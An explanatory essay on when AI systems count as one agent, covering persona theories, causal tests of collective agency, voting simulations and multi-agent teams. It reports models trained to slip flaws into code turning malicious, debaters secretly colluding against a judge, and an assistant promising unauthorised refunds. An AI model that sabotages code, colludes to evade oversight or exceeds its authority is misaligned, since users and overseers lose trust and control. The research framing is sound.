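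*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes having the same weights from sharing a reward, and training can give AIs one without the other. A developer could have Claude and GPT take turns writing, and reward them as a single player, although they have different weights. Conversely, if each copy of Juno earned rewards only for its own sales, the copies might learn to steal each other's customers despite having identical weights.

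What a model reads about itself may also affect its behaviour. Raymond Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues argued in *The Artificial Self* (2026) that a conversation, a model or a persona can each be a coherent identity for an AI system. In their experiments, changing which of these a model identified with sometimes changed its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. Developers may therefore be able to partly choose which one a model identifies with.

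### The persona as the agent

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described chatbots as role players in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They used the game of twenty questions to show that a conversation need not contain one settled character. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks some questions and then asks what the object was. If the user has the model generate its last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" every time. (A model that wrote its choice in private notes before the game could do the same.)

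Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this idea into a method of prediction. A language model first learns to continue texts by and about real and fictional people, which requires it to represent what those people believe and want. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, an observer can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant believes and wants, much as a reader would with a character in a novel. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas more loosely, as collections of tendencies that occur together, so that knowing one helps to predict the others.

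The best evidence for the persona model comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training examples included a user asking for insecure code. A table of habits, like Otto's at the lunch stall, would not predict either result. The persona model explains both, because someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is only being helpful.

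Marks and colleagues applied this explanation to results that were already known, and some of their other explanations are too flexible. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that Haiku was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but if humanlike behaviour supports the persona model and strange behaviour is explained as a failed portrayal, hardly any behaviour could count against the persona model.

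They leave open whether anything besides the persona has goals. On one view, the model is an alien creature with its own goals, and the Assistant is its mask. This creature is often called a shoggoth, after the monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On the opposite view, the model runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own.

A coin-toss experiment gives some evidence against the purest form of the second view. In a user's message, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave heads an 88 per cent chance and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, including some that swapped heads and tails, it tended to favour the outcome that led to the preferred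 task. Before its training as an assistant, the same model put the odds near even. The Assistant's preferences therefore influenced text that was supposed to be the user's. This does not require a shoggoth, since the training might just have taught the model to predict pleasant events around the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, a simple mechanism that selects personas. If training rewards a chatbot for holding people's attention, the mechanism might switch personas whenever a user gets bored. The chatbot would then pursue attention even if none of its personas wanted it.

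### A causal test for collective agency

To decide when a group is one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two causal models. The detailed model includes every member, with its options and goals. The simpler one replaces the members with a single decision-maker who pursues one goal. The group counts as one agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions, which are deliberate changes to its situation or its members. In symbols, for every intervention *y* in a chosen set,

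$$P_{M;\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big)=P_{M^*;\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

Here *M* is the detailed model, with variables *V*, and *M\** is the simpler one, with variables *V\**. The function τ summarises detailed outcomes in the simpler model's terms, and ω translates interventions into those terms. On the left, an experimenter intervenes, lets all the members adjust and then summarises the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then lets the single decision-maker adjust. Each outcome must have the same probability under both procedures.

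The learning program made of an actor and a critic passes this test. Suppose it controls a delivery robot that can take the road or a canal path. Parcels arrive early 20 per cent of the time by road and 70 per cent by the path. The customer rewards the robot for 90 per cent of early parcels and 10 per cent of late ones. The critic learns to predict the reward from each route, and the actor takes the route with the higher prediction. For the path, the critic's prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

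The customer then starts going out in the mornings, so the two reward rates swap.

| | Critic's rating of the road | Critic's rating of the path | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer prefers early parcels | 0.26 | 0.66 | Path |
| Customer prefers late parcels | 0.74 | 0.34 | Road |

Although neither part aims at the reward, a single agent that wanted it would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any arrival times and rewards, provided the critic has learned to predict correctly. Their result solves a puzzle from earlier work. The program influences when the parcel arrives, yet a standard analysis of each part alone finds that neither has an incentive to do so. The incentive does appear when the program is modelled as one decision-maker.

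The proof covers changes to the world and to the action itself, but not tampering with the critic. Suppose an engineer freezes the critic just before the customer's habits change. The critic keeps rating the path at 0.66, so the actor keeps taking it and earns a reward only 34 per cent of the time. The two-part model predicts this mistake, but the single-agent model cannot because it does not include a critic.

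Sharing a goal does not guarantee that a group acts as one agent. Suppose two copies of a model must each save their work in an old or a new file format. Each scores 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if the formats differ. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. But if both copies are using the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep using it. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair becomes one agent if each copy chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice.

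They also prove that a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if none of its members changes its strategy in response to anything, as long as the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts. This result could eventually help with debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate fails if the debaters secretly act as one agent with a different goal. However, the theorem would not rule this out for debaters who respond to each other's strategies, as good debaters must.

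### Five countries under three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to see which voting rules turn a country into an agent. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen *i* benefits from pollution by their own country, *q*, but less and less as it increases, and suffers from the world's total pollution, *Q*:

$$U_i = a_i q - b_i q^2 - d_i Q^2$$

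The researchers reduced individual citizens' *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. The simpler model gives each country a single utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' tastes into changes in the countries' goals, and tested it on 500 new examples. The baseline forecast was that pollution would not change.

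| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the VCG rule, citizens report their utility functions, payments remove any reason to lie, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it chooses the middle vote. Under the last rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

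A country with three citizens shows why the results differ. Ignoring the rest of the world, let their utilities be 6*q* − *q*², 4*q* − *q*² and 2*q* − *q*², so their ideal levels of *q* are 3, 2 and 1. A campaign then lowers the 6 in the first citizen's utility to 5, which lowers that citizen's ideal level to 2.5.

| Voting rule | Pollution before | Pollution after |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2 | 1.83 |
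| Median voting | 2 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 2.5 |

The VCG country maximises the sum of the three utilities, which falls from 12*q* − 3*q*² to 11*q* − 3*q*². This sum has the same form as a citizen's utility, so the country acts exactly like one large citizen. The remaining 5 per cent error in the simulation arises because the network learned imperfectly. Under median voting, the country acts like its middle citizen, much as a court acts like its middle judge when the judges' views can be ordered on one scale. A change may put a different citizen in the middle, but in a large country the new one will want almost the same level as the old one. With a random dictator, the outcome depends more on who is drawn than on the campaign, so no single number is a good forecast. The network probably did worse than the baseline because it learned from chance patterns in the draws.

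The failure under the random dictator is partly due to how the researchers scored the forecasts. Their definition compares probabilities, so it allows for chance, but the experiment compared single numbers. A perfectly unified country that chose to decide by coin toss would also have scored badly.

The test behind the two good results has a more serious weakness. The network receives the changes in all 1,000 citizens' tastes and can give every country a new goal after each change. For any five pollution levels, some set of five goals would produce them, so the country model can match any voting rule whose results the network can learn, even one that serves no sensible purpose. The VCG result still holds because the algebra proves that each country is an agent. For median voting, a better test would derive each country's goal from its own citizens alone and compare the forecasts with those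 of a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents.

### Teams of language-model agents

Companies already sell AI systems that work as teams. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Claude Science has a coordinating agent that creates specialist agents for individual tasks, and a reviewer that checks their citations and calculations. Anthropic says users can also fork a session at any point to compare two approaches. After a fork, both sessions have the same past. To predict them, an observer needs to know only what each reads next, not which is the "original".

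A much larger team searched DNA databases in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found an enzyme system of unknown function "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) puts the number of Claude agents at roughly 950 and says that the system comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It also reports that a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the biologist's team had been sharing its research with Claude.

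The dispute bears on how much the agents directed the search themselves. But even if they had no help, the discovery alone would not show that they formed one agent. Each could have searched its own part of the databases and sent the results to a single collector, without responding to any of the others. Anthropic could test this by telling a few agents partway through a search that biologists already know about the most promising enzymes. If the team acts as one agent, the other members should also switch to new targets.

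In controlled experiments, copies of the same model have often failed to act as one. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) had five copies share a simulated lake. The fish left after each month's fishing double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes, so a single owner would take 50 tonnes a month forever. Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed. Across this task and two similar ones, involving a shared pasture and pollution, even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that identical weights don't ensure cooperation.

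Being identical can make coordination harder. Suppose ten copies must each name a number so that the total is 200, and they learn only whether the last total was too high or too low. If they all say 15, the total is too low. If they then all say 25, it is too high, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. Christoph Riedl (2025) used a similar game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Giving the agents different personas made their behaviour differ in stable ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement each other as they worked towards the target.

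Whether a team does better than a single agent also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with several kinds of team. On a financial task that divides into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. A single agent has the whole plan available, but team members have to spend effort passing it on and can lose parts of it.

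### Agents made of agents

Kulveit wants a general theory of such systems, which he calls hierarchical agency. Game theory explains how a given set of players will act, but not when several players count as one. Kulveit's theory would describe a company and its employees in the same mathematical terms, while allowing them to hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. It would also cover the conflicting desires within one person, which make it hard to say what an AI assistant should do for that person. Kulveit hopes it could also define what it means for a whole to treat its parts kindly. Lee and colleagues' pooling of probabilities and Ngo's coalitional agency are steps towards such a theory.

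One objection to theories that assume agents at every level is that the components of an AI system are usually not agents, so these theories could easily describe agents that do not exist. A program that runs language models may include fixed steps that only pass text along, and its "reviewer" may be the same model with a different instruction. A developer who trains a single model to be both helpful and harmless may describe it as having two parts that pursue these aims, but nobody has shown that such parts exist as separate agents.

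Kulveit's answer is to apply Dennett's criterion at each level, counting something as an agent only if treating it as one helps predict what it does. The delivery robot's program meets the criterion at both levels. Treating the whole program as one agent lets us predict how it will respond if the customer's habits change, and treating the actor as an agent that seeks high ratings lets us predict what happens when the critic is frozen. A step that only passes text along doesn't meet the criterion, because it is simpler to describe what the step does than to attribute a goal to it.

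*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (Christian List, 2021) compares AI systems with group agents, such as companies. Both are non-human but can represent the world, have goals and act on those goals. Both can also cause harm that no individual intended or foresaw. List tentatively argues that some AI systems, like companies, could bear responsibility for what they do. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act on moral reasons or someone has agreed to accept liability for them.

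A company is easier to hold responsible, however, because it has a registered name, assets and a board. The legal article *How to Count AIs* argues that the first question after an AI system causes harm will be "Which AI Did It?", and that this is hard to answer because AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. Suppose Juno starts promising customers refunds that the shop never authorised. If other shops' assistants running on the same weights make the same promises, the developer should retrain the model. If Juno makes them whichever model it runs on, the shop should rewrite Juno's instructions. If the promises began when the program stored a mistaken note about refunds, someone should correct the note.
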